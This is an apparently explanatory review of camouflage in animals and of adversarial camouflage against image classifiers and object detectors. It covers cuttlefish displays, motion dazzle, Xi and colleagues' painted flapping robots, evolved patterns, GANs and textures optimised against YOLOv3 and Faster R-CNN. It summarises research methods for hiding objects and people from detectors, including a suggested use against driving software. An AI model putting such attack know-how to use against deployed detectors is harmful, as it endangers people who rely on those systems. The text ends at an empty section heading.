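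The researchers first tested whether moving stripes affect a crab's reaction. They held each of 55 shore crabs in place on a ball floating on air, so that it could walk without going anywhere, and showed it ellipses on a screen. Each ellipse grew for ten seconds, like an approaching predator. The ellipses were plain, had stationary stripes or had stripes moving downwards, and each type appeared at five levels of contrast. A scorer who did not know which ellipse a crab had seen recorded whether it reacted, for example by freezing, speeding up or tucking in its legs. At high contrast, the crabs were less likely to react to ellipses with moving stripes than to the other two types.

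The team also filmed 28 hunts by at least 17 wild cuttlefish in Indonesia, using crabs tethered on thread. The cuttlefish approached quickly at first, then slowed to an average of 8.2 cm a second and began the display about a metre from the crab. An average of 2.2 stripes a second passed down the head and arms. This rate rose by 0.5 stripes a second for every extra 5.9 cm a second of speed, as expected if the stripes have to mask looming, which is stronger when the cuttlefish approaches faster.

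Finally, the researchers estimated what a crab would perceive. They blurred videos to match the sharpness and speed of crab vision, then used a computer model to detect movement by comparing neighbouring points from frame to frame. They scored how strongly the movement favoured one direction, from 0 (spread evenly in all directions) to 1 (all in one direction). A plain growing ellipse scored 0 because its edges moved outwards on every side. The ellipse with moving stripes scored 0.92.

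Wild cuttlefish gave a similar but less extreme result. Eight displays with moving stripes scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.09 for eight in which the cuttlefish took up the same posture but turned pale olive green. The stripes made the overall visible movement about nine times stronger, but most of it was downwards, a direction that crabs have not evolved to associate with an approaching predator.

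The three results support the same explanation, though none of them shows that the stripes help a wild cuttlefish catch more crabs. The crabs on the treadmill came from the coast near Bristol and had probably never encountered such a display. That made them suitable for testing the mechanism, but crabs that live alongside the cuttlefish may have evolved a defence against the display.

### Flicker-fusion camouflage

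In flicker-fusion camouflage, an animal moves so fast that its stripes blur into one tone resembling the background, which makes it harder to detect. The stripes blur when light and dark alternate faster than the observer's visual system can resolve. Every visual system has such a limit, called the critical flicker-fusion frequency.

Stripes can blur together only if they run across the direction of travel, so that light and dark alternate as the animal passes. The number of alternations a second is the animal's speed divided by the combined width of one light and one dark stripe. Santon and colleagues put the limit of what crabs can distinguish at about 60 a second. Stripes that repeat every 2 cm would therefore blur for a crab if the animal moved faster than 1.2 metres a second. Stripes half as wide would blur above 0.6 metres a second. Dim light and distance also help.

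Some of the first experimental evidence came from tests with praying mantises as the observers. Umeton and colleagues (2019) showed mantises (*Sphodromantis lineola*) computer-generated prey moving across a screen. Tan and colleagues report that the mantises found prey with narrow stripes across the direction of movement harder to detect than prey with wide stripes. Narrow stripes also hid prey better than a pattern that matched the background. Tan and Elgar add that boldly patterned prey became harder to detect as its speed increased. Blurring would produce both effects, since narrower stripes and higher speeds both increase the number of stripes passing a given point each second.

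It is less clear whether real prey benefit from blurring. The idea came from people watching snakes, whose bands seemed to merge into a single colour as the snakes fled and reappear when they stopped. The sudden change could also help the snake in other ways, for example by making the predator hesitate or keep searching along the path the snake was following. Titcomb and colleagues calculated that some harmless snakes with coral-snake bands move fast enough to blur in the eyes of birds that hunt by day. But a comparison across snake species found no relationship between crosswise stripes and speed.

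Tan and colleagues consider the theory's main weakness to be the lack of evidence that wild animals move fast enough to blur their stripes. Birds can resolve very rapid flicker, so a pattern that blurs for a mammal may remain clear to a hawk. Many predators also follow prey with their eyes or head, which can keep the stripes from blurring. Experiments with birds are difficult because ordinary computer screens may not refresh fast enough for the birds to see the stripes move smoothly.

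### Motion dazzle

Motion dazzle patterns, unlike flicker-fusion camouflage, stay visible and mislead the observer. The idea is familiar from the dazzle-painted ships of the First World War, and biologists have applied it to animals with bold stripes or zigzags. It could protect prey that a predator has already detected, because the predator may misjudge the prey's movement and strike in the wrong place.

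Lengthwise stripes may be particularly suited to making a moving animal hard to track. As a striped snake slides past, each part of the pattern looks much like the part before it, so an observer has few marks to follow. Comparisons between species fit this explanation. Striped lizards tend to be more mobile than camouflaged ones, and snakes with lengthwise stripes more often flee, while those with bands or blotches more often rely on camouflage or aggression. But these correlations don't show that the stripes mislead predators.

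In most of the experiments, people tried to catch targets on a computer screen. In several, they caught targets with stripes or zigzags less often than plain white or background-matching ones. In one experiment with virtual lizards, lengthwise stripes made the lizard seem slower than it was, and people more often struck towards its rear. This error could save a real lizard, because many species can shed their tails.

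Other experiments with people gave weaker or conflicting results. Tan and colleagues report that the best direction for the stripes varied with how the target moved and how people had to catch it. Contrast, stripe width and the background also mattered. People caught a striped target even less often when it moved within a group, but striped targets became easier to detect when speeds varied. Tan and Elgar note that small targets seem to benefit more than large ones, while the effect of speed is unclear.

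Researchers have tested birds much less. Hämäläinen and colleagues (2015) found that wild great tits had more trouble catching moving artificial prey when it was striped than when it was plain brown. This is evidence that dazzle can affect a real predator, but it doesn't show how live striped prey would fare in the wild. Tan and colleagues expect the effect to depend on the predator, because species perceive visual illusions differently.

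Cuttlefish can change their pattern to suit the situation, and the patterns they use while moving are some evidence against dazzle as a general solution. The European cuttlefish switches to a low-contrast grey when it moves across different backgrounds, and Tan and Elgar report that moving cuttlefish typically avoid high-contrast patterns.

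## The praying-mantis proposal of 2021: painted and flapping robots

Xi and colleagues took the praying mantis as their model because it stays hidden both at rest and in motion. They wanted to disguise a moving object without knowing which network the disguise had to fool. Earlier physical attacks had used stationary objects, even when the camera was in a moving car, and the team believed theirs was the first in which the object itself moved. They tested the idea on three flying robots with flapping wings. They first presented the work at a workshop in 2020, in a five-page paper that describes a demonstration rather than a full study.

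### A disguise for networks that do not exist yet

A pattern computed against one network may stop working when the defender installs another, so Xi and colleagues concluded that an effective physical attack must work against any system, including future ones. They proposed that an object should blend into the background in a complex environment and mimic a living organism in a simple one. These designs correspond to background matching and mimicry in animals.

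Their worry that patterns will stop working is reasonable. For example, nearly all the methods that had hidden road signs from research models failed on the four commercial cars described earlier.

A perfect background match would hide an object from any network, however it was trained, because nothing in the image would distinguish the object from its surroundings. Real disguises are never that good, and a future network could learn to use any difference that remains. Xi and colleagues allow for this when they mention hidden objects that only subtle irregularities of shape give away.

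Another reason mimicry might still work after a defender changes networks is that trying to catch a good imitation butterfly risks false alarms over real butterflies with any network. The risk is greatest when members of a class look very different from one another, because many imitations will then resemble some real member. A rough imitation is less secure because a better network can learn the many differences between it and a real butterfly.

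There is also evidence that networks share some weaknesses, which an attacker could exploit without tailoring the attack to a particular network. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) turned and moved computer models of 30 familiar objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and recorded how the classifier Inception-v3 labelled them. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3% of random poses. The poses it mislabelled with high confidence also fooled two other classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, more than 99% of the time, and the detector YOLOv3 75.5% of the time.

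AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, so a simpler explanation for the classifiers' apparently near-perfect transfer is that all these networks perform badly on unusual views. This still helps Xi and colleagues' case, because a weakness that many networks share might persist when a defender swaps one for another. However, all four networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the result does not show how long the weakness lasts.

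### Butterfly patterns on a bird-shaped robot

The three robots had the same shape, with the head and body of a bird, a tail like a small aircraft's, and two pairs of wings, one coloured and one transparent. Xi and colleagues painted one robot's body black and its wings orange with black stripes, copying a butterfly. They left the second in its original colours, with white wings, and added only a few black dots. They painted the third black, with some white dots on the wings and tail, to resemble a mostly black butterfly.

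The team filmed each robot in flight and extracted frames at equal intervals. They first ran the frames through a ready-made version of Inception V3, which sorts images into 1,000 classes. It labeled frames as several kinds of butterfly, but also as "necklace", "sweatshirt", "umbrella" and "bow tie", and never as "bird". The classifier had to assign one of its classes to each frame, although, as the researchers acknowledged, none matched the robots exactly.

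They then retrained Inception V3 three times on nine classes: bird, butterfly, robot, frog, lion, black cat, white rat, fish and jellyfish. Each time, the robot class contained frames of two of the robots, and the team tested the classifier on frames of the third.

| Robot tested | Robots in the training class | Frames | Labelled "butterfly" | Labelled "robot" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
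| Orange | White, black | 240 | 233 (97%) | 7 (3%) | None |
| White | Orange, black | 264 | 182 (69%) | 82 (31%) | None |
| Black | Orange, white | 203 | 1 (0.5%) | 195 (96%) | 4 "bird", 3 "black cat" |

Xi and colleagues explain these results by what they call superposition. Each robot combines features of a bird, an aircraft and a butterfly, and the classifier assigns the label for one of them. On this account, the orange pattern was a strong sign of a butterfly, while black paint made the robot's shape stand out. The researchers admit that they do not know in advance which feature will determine the label, which is a serious limitation for an attacker deciding how to paint an object.

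### What the frame counts can support

The percentages look precise because each comes from more than 200 frames. But all the frames of a robot came from one video, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing. Statisticians allow for this with a simple formula. If the results for any two frames have a correlation of r, then n frames carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 240 frames and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 10 independent frames. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about two.

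Xi and colleagues give no estimate of the correlation, but another analysis in their paper suggests that it was high. They plotted the frames alongside photographs of real birds and butterflies, with similar images placed close together. The photographs formed two large, loose clusters, while each robot's frames formed a small, tight one. The experiment is therefore closer to three trials than to 707. A flight in different light or against a different background might have given quite different percentages.

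The result for the orange robot has a more basic problem, which is the distribution shift that sceptics describe. When the researchers tested it, the classifier's robot class contained only the white robot and the black one, whereas orange wings with black stripes are common among butterflies. A classifier that relied mainly on colour would label the orange robot a butterfly even if its shape were clear.

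Colour could also explain why the black robot fared so differently. The orange robot had a black body, so the robot class already included a good deal of black when the team tested the black robot. The wings of the orange and white robots were colours that neither training robot had. Three videos are too few to settle whether colour is a better explanation than superposition. A fairer test would add other orange robots to the training class. If the system still classified the orange robot as a butterfly, a gap in the training images could not fully explain the result.

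The white robot comes closest to a control, because it was almost in its original colours. The classifier still labelled it "butterfly" in 69% of frames. Xi and colleagues take this as evidence that even small changes to a moving object cause some confusion, but they did not test the robot without its dots. The classifier might have mislabelled the plain robot just as often. If so, the dots had no effect, and the orange robot's full paint job raised the rate from 69% to 97%, rather than from near zero.

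All the robot footage came from one camera, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the look of the footage as well as the robots. If so, the black robot's result is weaker evidence that the classifier recognised the robot itself. The orange paint would also have been a more effective disguise than the result alone suggests, because it had to outweigh the familiar look of the footage.

Retraining is one way a defender can respond, so the retraining results also bear on the argument about future networks. After retraining on footage of just two other robots, the classifier labelled the black robot correctly in 96% of frames, so at least one of the three disguises failed against a simple update. The orange disguise still worked after retraining, but the added footage included no orange robots.

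Xi and colleagues add that the network is far less accurate than people on complex objects, but they did not ask any people to label the frames. A person would probably recognise a flapping machine in a clear frame, though they might do less well with a blurred one.

### A detector that found nothing

In their other experiment, the team ran the object detector YOLOv3 on the same three videos. It found no objects in two of them. In the video of the black robot, it detected two "remotes", with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.61, while the robot briefly flew with its back steadily towards the camera. The boxes were around white dots on the robot's tail. Xi and colleagues concluded that flapping can make a detector "blind".

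Judging this result requires knowing what the detector could have reported. Xi and colleagues write that YOLOv3 can detect up to 9,000 kinds of object, but Redmon and Farhadi (2018), who created the detector, describe a version in *YOLOv3* that detects 80. *YOLO*, the website that Xi and colleagues cite for the system, also offers a ready-made version trained on those 80 classes. The larger number fits an earlier detector, which Redmon and Farhadi (2016) describe in *YOLO9000*. They trained it on images that had labelled boxes and many more that had only labels.

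The 80 classes include birds, aeroplanes, remotes and clocks, but not butterflies or robots. During training, YOLOv3 learns to give a box high confidence when it overlaps a labelled object and low confidence when it doesn't. Unlabelled objects count as background. If the team used this version, an empty result for a robot painted like a butterfly may be what the detector was trained to produce. At most, it could be faulted for missing a resemblance to a bird or an aeroplane.

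The label "remote" suggests the 80-class version, which has a class with exactly that name. But according to a caption in the paper, the version used for one still frame had learned 9,000 classes. If the team also used such a version for the videos, the list is a weaker excuse, although that kind of detector had gaps too. YOLO9000 averaged 16 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for classes it had learned without labelled boxes. Its best scores, 50 to 61, were for animals, and it scored zero on some other classes. Redmon and Farhadi explain that what the detector had learned about finding familiar animals carried over to new ones, but not to clothing or equipment.

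Xi and colleagues do not report testing YOLOv3 on a video of a real butterfly or of a robot hanging motionless. These two simple controls would have made the experiment much more informative. If YOLOv3 also missed the real butterfly, its failure to find the robots would be little evidence that their disguise works. If it missed the motionless robot, flapping couldn't be the reason. Without these tests, the experiment cannot separate the effects of movement, paint and the detector's lack of a matching class.

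### What the flapping contributed

Xi and colleagues suggest that flapping fools the detector because it reduces the dependency between successive frames. In an ordinary video, each frame is much like the one before, and a system that combines frames can use this similarity. A rapidly flapping object changes more from frame to frame, so earlier frames help less in interpreting the next.

This can't explain a failure of the network itself, because YOLOv3 takes one image at a time and so never depended on earlier frames. *You Only Look Once* (2015), the paper on the original version, notes that the detector resembles a tracking system when connected to a webcam but still processes each image individually. Most later versions work the same way. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos*, Quan, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) had to alter the first layers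 of a newer YOLO detector so that it could use several frames together. With seven frames instead of one, a small version's accuracy score at finding pedestrians rose from 79.7 to 85.5, while a larger version's fell slightly, from 88.2 to 86.7.

The software around the network might have made a difference, however. ROS's *demo.c*, an older copy of the program that runs this family of detectors on video, averages the network's outputs over three frames before drawing any boxes. This could explain why YOLOv3 found nothing in the white robot's video but did detect something when Xi and colleagues ran it on separate frames. There, it drew a box labelled "clock" around the black dots on the robot's wing, with a score of 0.58.

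If the "clock" appeared in one frame but not in the frames on either side, averaging 0.58 with two zeros would give 0.19. That is below the usual threshold of 0.25, so the program would have shown nothing, and rapid change between frames would have hidden the detection after all. But the cause would be a display setting that an engineer could easily change, and the hidden detection was wrong anyway. Xi and colleagues do not say which program they used, and the different lists of classes could also explain the discrepancy.

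The researchers offer two other explanations that fit a detector of this kind better. Flapping blurred many frames, and the robots kept turning, so the camera recorded different sides of them. Both problems can affect a single frame. Quan and colleagues also list motion blur and abrupt changes in appearance among the conditions that make detectors less reliable.

Alcorn and colleagues provide the best evidence that changing views could be enough to fool a network. Their images were sharp and showed objects from the networks' own training classes, so neither blur nor a missing class could explain the errors. Even when Inception-v3 had labelled a pose correctly, tilting the object by as little as 8 degrees could produce a wrong label. A robot that turns in flight passes through many such angles. But some of the study's random poses showed distant objects that took up little of the image, so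 the low success rate of 3% overstates the effect of rotation alone.

The robot videos also contain evidence against a large effect of movement. The retrained classifier labelled the black robot correctly in 195 of 203 frames, all from a video of it flapping and turning, so blur and changing views had not removed the information needed to recognise it. Comparing this result with YOLOv3's suggests that training mattered more than movement, although the comparison isn't exact, because the classifier had trained on similar footage and had only nine labels to choose from, while YOLOv3 had to find the robot in the whole frame.

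The detector briefly reported "remotes" while the robot was showing the camera a steady view, which gives some support to the idea that movement had been suppressing detections the rest of the time. But that view also exposed the dots on the tail. The detector did not recognise the robot even then, and may have responded to a pattern that resembled buttons.

Xi and colleagues also mention that YOLOv3 failed to detect a man rolling a kayak as it floated down a river. "Person" is among the 80 classes, so a missing class can't explain the failure. But a man rolling a kayak is upside down or under water part of the time, and the paddle and boat may hide much of the rest of him. The example shows that a detector can miss an object that an untrained observer would consider easy, but it doesn't show that motion caused the failure.

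The researchers propose testing whether motion detection, or some control over which frames the system uses, would reduce the problem. They also suggest trying recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next. The dependency between frames would matter in such a network, so the researchers could use one to test their explanation.

### From the mantis to the robots

The mantis looks and moves like a plant. The robots instead had butterfly patterns on a bird-like body, and they flapped because that is how they fly. Xi and colleagues did not match the flapping to the movement of a real butterfly or of anything else an observer might ignore.

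A mantis's sway would be motion masquerade, which depends on the observer mistaking the movement for something harmless. If the robots' flapping had any effect, it was by spoiling the image, and a movement unlike anything in nature would do that just as well. A successful result would therefore have been evidence for rapid movement as a defence, but only weak evidence for copying the mantis.

The painted patterns are closer to the proposal, since the orange robot resembled a living organism. But the team chose the patterns by eye, and the evidence that they worked comes from one classifier with an unusual gap in its training. The experiments did not test the other design, an object that blends into a complex background. They also did not compare the same disguise across several old and new networks, which is necessary to support the claim that it doesn't depend on any one model.

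No later study appears to have repeated or extended the robot experiments, although others have worked on parts of the idea. *Location-Free Camouflage Generation Network* (2022) describes blending an object into the background of a picture so that people struggle to find it and a network mislabels it, for example labeling a rhino as a stone. It also suggests putting such images on real objects to interfere with driving software, but this would be harder because a real object has to match its background from every possible camera angle.

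Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, also used a flying robot as the attacker, but for a different purpose. Their robot carries a printed image into the view of another flying robot, which a network steers using camera images. They optimised the printed image and its position together, and tested the method on a publicly available network and set of images. The attacker moves to put the printed image in the right place, and that image is again computed against a particular network.

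## Letting camouflage evolve against an observer

The researchers who painted the flapping robots chose the colours by eye. Others think it is better to copy the evolutionary process that gave animals their patterns. A program that does this only needs a record of which patterns the observer finds and how quickly, so it can work with black-box access.

Selection can also find patterns that no designer would think of. *The Camouflage Machine* (Fennell, Talas and colleagues, 2021) described each pattern with nine numbers, three for each of two colours and three for the texture. That allowed 6.18 × 10¹⁷ patterns, and testing them all at one a second would take almost 20 billion years. Selection can start from random patterns and keep those that work, instead of relying on the handful a designer can try.

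### A genetic algorithm, step by step

A genetic algorithm is a program that improves a set of candidates by selection over many rounds, called generations. It stores each candidate as a list of values, its genes. Suppose six patterns have two genes each, one for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and one for stripe width. A volunteer searches for each pattern on a picture of tree bark, and the program records how long each search takes.

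| Pattern | Lightness | Stripe width (mm) | Survival time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B | 30 | 8 | 2.1 |
| C | 45 | 3 | 1.8 |
| D | 60 | 6 | 1.2 |
| E | 75 | 9 | 0.8 |
| F | 90 | 5 | 0.6 |

The first step is selection. The program keeps the two patterns that survived longest, B and C, and deletes the other four.

In the second step, recombination, B and C produce four offspring to replace the deleted patterns. For each gene, an offspring gets a randomly weighted average of its parents' values. One offspring might take 60% of its lightness from B and 40% from C, which gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 45 = 36. If it takes 20% of its stripe width from B and 80% from C, its stripes are 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 mm wide.

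The third step is mutation, a random change to some of the genes. If mutation adds 1.5 mm to the stripe width, the offspring has a lightness of 36 and stripes 5.5 mm wide.

Suppose the bark has a lightness of 40 and markings about 6 mm wide. The program never receives these figures, yet the offspring is closer to them than either parent. Another offspring might mutate to a lightness of 65, but the volunteer would probably find it quickly, and the program would delete it in the next round. The two parents and four offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

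### People as predators

*CamoEvo* (Hancock and Troscianko, 2022) is a free toolbox that works this way, with people as the predators. It draws patterns with equations that biologists use to explain how spots and stripes form on animals' skin. Each generation has 24 patterns, and the player clicks on each one as soon as they see it. The toolbox then deletes the two-thirds that were found fastest. A good pattern can do badly by chance, for example by landing in an obvious place, so the top three in each generation are safe from deletion in the next.

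Evolution takes 10 to 30 generations of one or two minutes each. In a demonstration, volunteers searched for triangles on photographs of scrubland, leaf litter and spring vegetation. Nine populations of triangles, three for each habitat, evolved for 15 generations each. Survival times rose in all three habitats, though more slowly in the vegetation, and the triangles' average colours moved closer to the background. Players probably got better at the task too, so the patterns had to improve faster than the players did for survival times to rise.

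### Wild birds as predators

In *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns under selection*, Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024) adapted the toolbox for wild birds. They covered small 3D-printed shells with the evolved patterns and hid mealworm and suet underneath. Each population had 24 shells, set out four to a tray on either smooth or furrowed gravel. A string ran from each shell to a rack of coloured marbles. When a bird turned over a shell, it released a marble, which recorded the order of attack. The last two shells attacked in each tray survived and bred.

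The first run ended after 11 generations, when the carrion crows stopped coming. The second, mainly with a robin, lasted 16. Across both runs, the birds encountered 1,296 shells.

The gains were small and inconsistent. In the crows' smooth trays, the average colour difference between shells and gravel fell from 10.3 to 9.3 just noticeable differences, a difference a bird could still see easily. The difference in brightness fell further, from 7.1 to 3.5. On furrowed gravel, the same crows' choices made the colour match slightly worse. Only edge disruption improved in all four populations.

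To find out why, the team repeated the experiment on a screen with 12 volunteers and ran control populations in which the program picked the survivors at random. Patterns that could use the same wide range of colours as in the field evolved no better camouflage than the controls. Patterns restricted to colours close to the gravel's improved on every measure and took longer to find, although only their gains in average colour and brightness clearly exceeded those of the controls. The team thinks the volunteers learned faster than the conspicuous patterns could improve, and advises caution about the specific results from the field.

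This seriously limits the case for copying the process, because selection worked reliably here only after someone had limited the colours to ones near the right answer. A designer with a new observer may not know which colours those are.

### What evolved in sun and shade

A much larger experiment gave clearer results. Hancock, Cuthill and Troscianko (2026), in *Shining a light on camouflage evolution*, photographed 28 British habitats in direct sunlight and again under a tent that imitated an overcast sky. They then evolved patterns on a small, rounded button, which a program inserted into the photographs with realistic shading. Each habitat had one population in sunlight, one in diffuse light and one in a mixture, for a total of 84 populations. Selection ran for 20 generations, with 1,764 online players. Each game covered one generation of one population, which limited the effect of practice,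 though people could play more than once.

Median survival time rose from 649 to 1,026 milliseconds. Of the 84 populations, 65 improved, and most of those that didn't were on backgrounds with little variation. Patterns improved most in direct sunlight, probably because shadows made the background more complex. They also became darker and higher in contrast there, with markings that ran more consistently in one direction.

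Sunlight also favoured countershading, in which an animal is darker on top and paler underneath, cancelling the shading that reveals a rounded body. In theory, this should help most on open ground, where the shading is strongest. But it didn't help on gravel, and some populations evolved the reverse. Hancock and colleagues suggest that targets there survived better if they looked like pebbles, which have shading of their own. Many evolved targets did resemble a single object, particularly a stone. This is the best example of selection producing something the program's designers hadn't planned, since the program rewarded only survival time and some targets apparently evolved masquerade.

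The findings about which features evolved come mostly from successful runs, because the team excluded populations that became easier to find. The camouflage only delayed the players, who ran out of time in fewer than 1% of 42,336 searches, even with a limit of 15 seconds. A short delay may save a moth from a passing bird, but a detector processes the whole frame at once, so a pattern that slows a person's search may give no protection against it.

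### A program in place of the players

Human players limit how many patterns a study can test. Hancock, Briolat and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly wing patterns in flight create powerful illusory motion cues*, replaced them with a computer model of how birds detect motion. This let the team evolve 57,600 wing patterns on simulated flapping butterflies. The model estimates how much motion the image contains in each direction, and one of the scores used for selection was

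forwards confusion = (B − F) / (B + F),

where B is the strength of the backward motion and F that of the forward motion. If B is 3 and F is 5, the score is −0.25. If the two are reversed, it is +0.25, and most of the apparent motion is in the wrong direction.

After 20 generations of selection for this score, the patterns resembled those of real European butterflies more closely than randomly generated patterns did. In a separate test, 100 people tried to hit images of five real species in flight. From the lowest-scoring species to the highest-scoring, the centre of the attacks shifted backwards by about 38% of a body length. This supports motion dazzle, which had mixed results in earlier experiments with rigid targets. However, this test used natural patterns, so it doesn't show that the evolved ones would mislead anyone.

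### Reynolds's evolving predators

Only the prey evolved in these experiments. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) simulated the evolution of both 400 prey and 40 predators. The prey are patterned disks on photographs of natural scenes such as gravel or fallen leaves. Each predator is a neural network that takes in an image and estimates the location of the most conspicuous disk.

A prey's genes are a small program for drawing its texture. The program is a tree in which each branch is an instruction, such as "spots", "stripes" or "warp", that can contain other instructions. An offspring inherits one parent's tree, with a random branch replaced by one from the other parent. If one parent has blue spots on white and the other has green and grey stripes, their offspring could have striped spots on white. Mutation then slightly changes the numbers in the tree, such as the size of the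 spots. Swapping branches can produce new kinds of pattern, whereas averaging the parents' values only adjusts features the designer listed in advance.

Reynolds first trained one network to find a conspicuous disk in 500,000 artificial images, made by varying 20,000 originals. Each predator in the starting population is a copy of this network with small random changes to its 3.2 million parameters. During its life, a predator keeps up to 500 of the scenes it has hunted in and continues to train on them. The program places the prey itself, so nobody has to label the scenes by hand.

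At each step, the program picks three prey and three predators at random and places the prey on a random part of a photograph. The predators' estimates then decide what happens on each side:

- If the most accurate estimate falls inside a disk, the predator eats that prey. An offspring of the other two replaces it. If all three predators miss, the prey population stays the same.
- The least accurate predator may starve if its estimate missed every disk and it has succeeded in fewer than 40% of its last 20 hunts. A slightly altered copy of a surviving predator then takes its place.

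Selection here removes failures without giving the best individuals extra offspring. Reynolds chose this approach because favouring the best too strongly can leave too little variety for new solutions to appear.

A typical run has 12,000 steps and takes about three and a half hours on a laptop. To measure progress, Reynolds tested the prey on the original trained network, which stayed fixed while the predators changed. In two runs on redwood leaf litter, the prey became much harder for this network to find over the first 5,000 steps or so, then improved slowly. The two runs scored nearly the same but produced quite different patterns, so there was more than one good way to hide on the same background.

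The method often failed on some backgrounds. Yellow flowers on green leaves were especially hard, because the photographs had large areas of mostly yellow, green or black, and a pattern that matches one area stands out in another. Reynolds estimates that runs succeed perhaps a third or half of the time on hard backgrounds and nearly always on easy ones. Even in typical runs, predators failed only 15% to 30% of the time, which suggests that a disguise may not keep working against a network that engineers keep retraining.

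The measure of success also has a weakness, because the fixed network is the ancestor of the predators that did the selecting, and a high score might reflect a flaw they all share. The early predators shared one such flaw, often picking the centre of the image wherever the prey were. Reynolds countered this bias by keeping prey away from the centre. He also reports that the best patterns can briefly fool a person, which suggests that the camouflage doesn't work only on his networks. But he picked most of the published examples by hand and did not run a formal test with people.

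### Colours for different eyes

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to learn from a sample of an observer's responses and predict the rest. Fennell, Talas and colleagues (2019) did this for single colours in *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*. Ten people searched photographs of an English forest and a Spanish desert for coloured spheres partly hidden by vegetation, both in full colour and with the images altered to simulate red-green colour blindness. Each combination of scene and vision provided 5,000 trials. The researchers trained neural networks on the search times and used them to predict the time for every colour a screen can show, about 16.8 million in full colour.

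| Scene | Colour vision | Hardest to find | Predicted time (ms) | Easiest to find | Predicted time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Normal | Dark green or khaki | 766 | Red, magenta, neon green | 387 |
| Forest | Simulated red-green colour-blind | Dark olive | 952 | Blue, white, bright yellow | 458 |
| Desert | Normal | Beige | 595 | Neon green | 374 |
| Desert | Simulated red-green colour-blind | Lighter beige | 781 | Light blue | 429 |

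Four new volunteers confirmed the order of easy, intermediate and hard colours. Fennell and colleagues use the results to explain why a tiger can hunt in a forest despite its orange coat. Deer, like most mammals, can't reliably tell orange from green, so the tiger is well hidden from its prey. A camera that records red and green separately would capture the difference between the two colours. But the simulation is approximate, because the volunteers had normal colour vision and lacked the experience of someone who has always been colour-blind.

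The 2021 *Camouflage Machine* extended this work from colours to patterns. A genetic algorithm chose which patterns to show next, and networks trained on people's responses predicted search times for patterns that nobody had seen. In the final test, people took significantly longer to find the best patterns than to find Disruptive Pattern Material, a design that British forces had used for over 40 years. Fennell and colleagues found these patterns by searching only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

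### Training a texture against a network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also sets two sides against each other. One network produces images and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *CamoGAN* (Talas, Fennell and colleagues, 2019) used this method to simulate an arms race between prey and predator, and the prey's patterns became progressively better at concealing them. The prey were flat triangles that represented moths on artificial bark.

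*GANmouflage* (Guo, Collins and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to three-dimensional objects, which no single texture can hide perfectly from every viewpoint. Its network receives photographs of a scene from several positions, along with the object's shape and location, and assigns a colour to each point on the object's surface. Training rewards textures that match the background from different viewpoints and that the discriminator can't distinguish from real patches of the scene.

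The researchers tested the textures on people, who had up to a minute to click on the hidden object. For cubes, people failed to click on the object in 54% of trials, compared with 45% for the best earlier method. For animal shapes, the figures were 62% and 53%. These objects were better hidden than the buttons in the lighting study, but the network had tailored each texture to one place in one scene. The objects also existed only as computer images, so they avoided the problems of printing and changing light.

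A GAN resembles an evolutionary arms race but lacks evolution's main advantage, which is that it works without access to the observer's inner workings. Training a GAN requires white-box access to the discriminator, because the discriminator's inner workings determine how the generator should change.

Later work has also used the contest between camouflage and predator to train better detectors, which a defender can use. *A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond* (2024) describes Camouflageator, in which one network makes hidden objects harder to see so that another learns to find them.

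### What the observer selects for

None of these studies tested an evolved pattern on a deployed detector, such as the one in a car. The observers were people, birds, a model of bird vision and networks that the researchers had trained. In principle, a detector could replace the player, since it returns a confidence score and can run without rest. Reynolds mentions earlier work that used genetic algorithms to create images that fool classifiers, so selection against a network is possible, at least for image files.

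Evolving camouflage on a physical object is much harder because every generation needs new objects. The experiment with birds took about a month per run for shells less than 2 cm long. The screen experiments avoided this by using still pictures and simple shapes. A vehicle would also face changing light and backgrounds that the selection never included.

Changing the observer also changes which patterns succeed. Patterns that evolve against people have to blend in, because people notice anything that doesn't. A detector may overlook an object that any passer-by would notice, such as the stickered stop sign, and selection against the detector alone would not weed out such patterns. Keeping them inconspicuous to people as well would require adding a human observer or limiting what the patterns can look like.

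*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns made of irregular cells in a fixed set of colours. A program adjusts only the points from which the cells grow, based on how detectors respond to the patterns. The patterns significantly reduced detectors' confidence, and the effect transferred between several network designs. The tests used digital images, and a physical trial is still to come.

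## Optimising a pattern against the network and making it look natural

Evolving a pattern takes many trials because each one shows only whether, or how quickly, the observer found the target. A designer with white-box access to the network can instead use its errors to adjust every part of a pattern at once. Natural or military camouflage then serves only to disguise the pattern from people.

### The case for starting with the network

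Camouflage that fools people may have almost no effect on a detector. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, dressed computer-generated people in different outfits and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on the images. It recognised a standing person in ordinary clothes 98% of the time. Army camouflage clothes, a pilot's cap and snow goggles reduced this rate only to 97%, and clothes covered in ordinary photographs reduced it to 96%. Patterns optimised against the detector reduced it to 7%.

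This comparison is a little unfair to camouflage, because the 20 scenes included bathrooms, living rooms and markets, where army clothing doesn't match anything. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, instead computed textures to match particular landscapes in a game engine. Matching alone, with no information from any detector, reduced the share of people that YOLOv3 found from 100% to 73% in a winter valley, 69% in a forest and 30% in a desert. Optimising the textures against YOLOv3 as well lowered these figures to 25%, 24% and 10%. Background matching can therefore hide a person from a network, but optimisation contributed more in the valley and the forest.

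### What the program minimises

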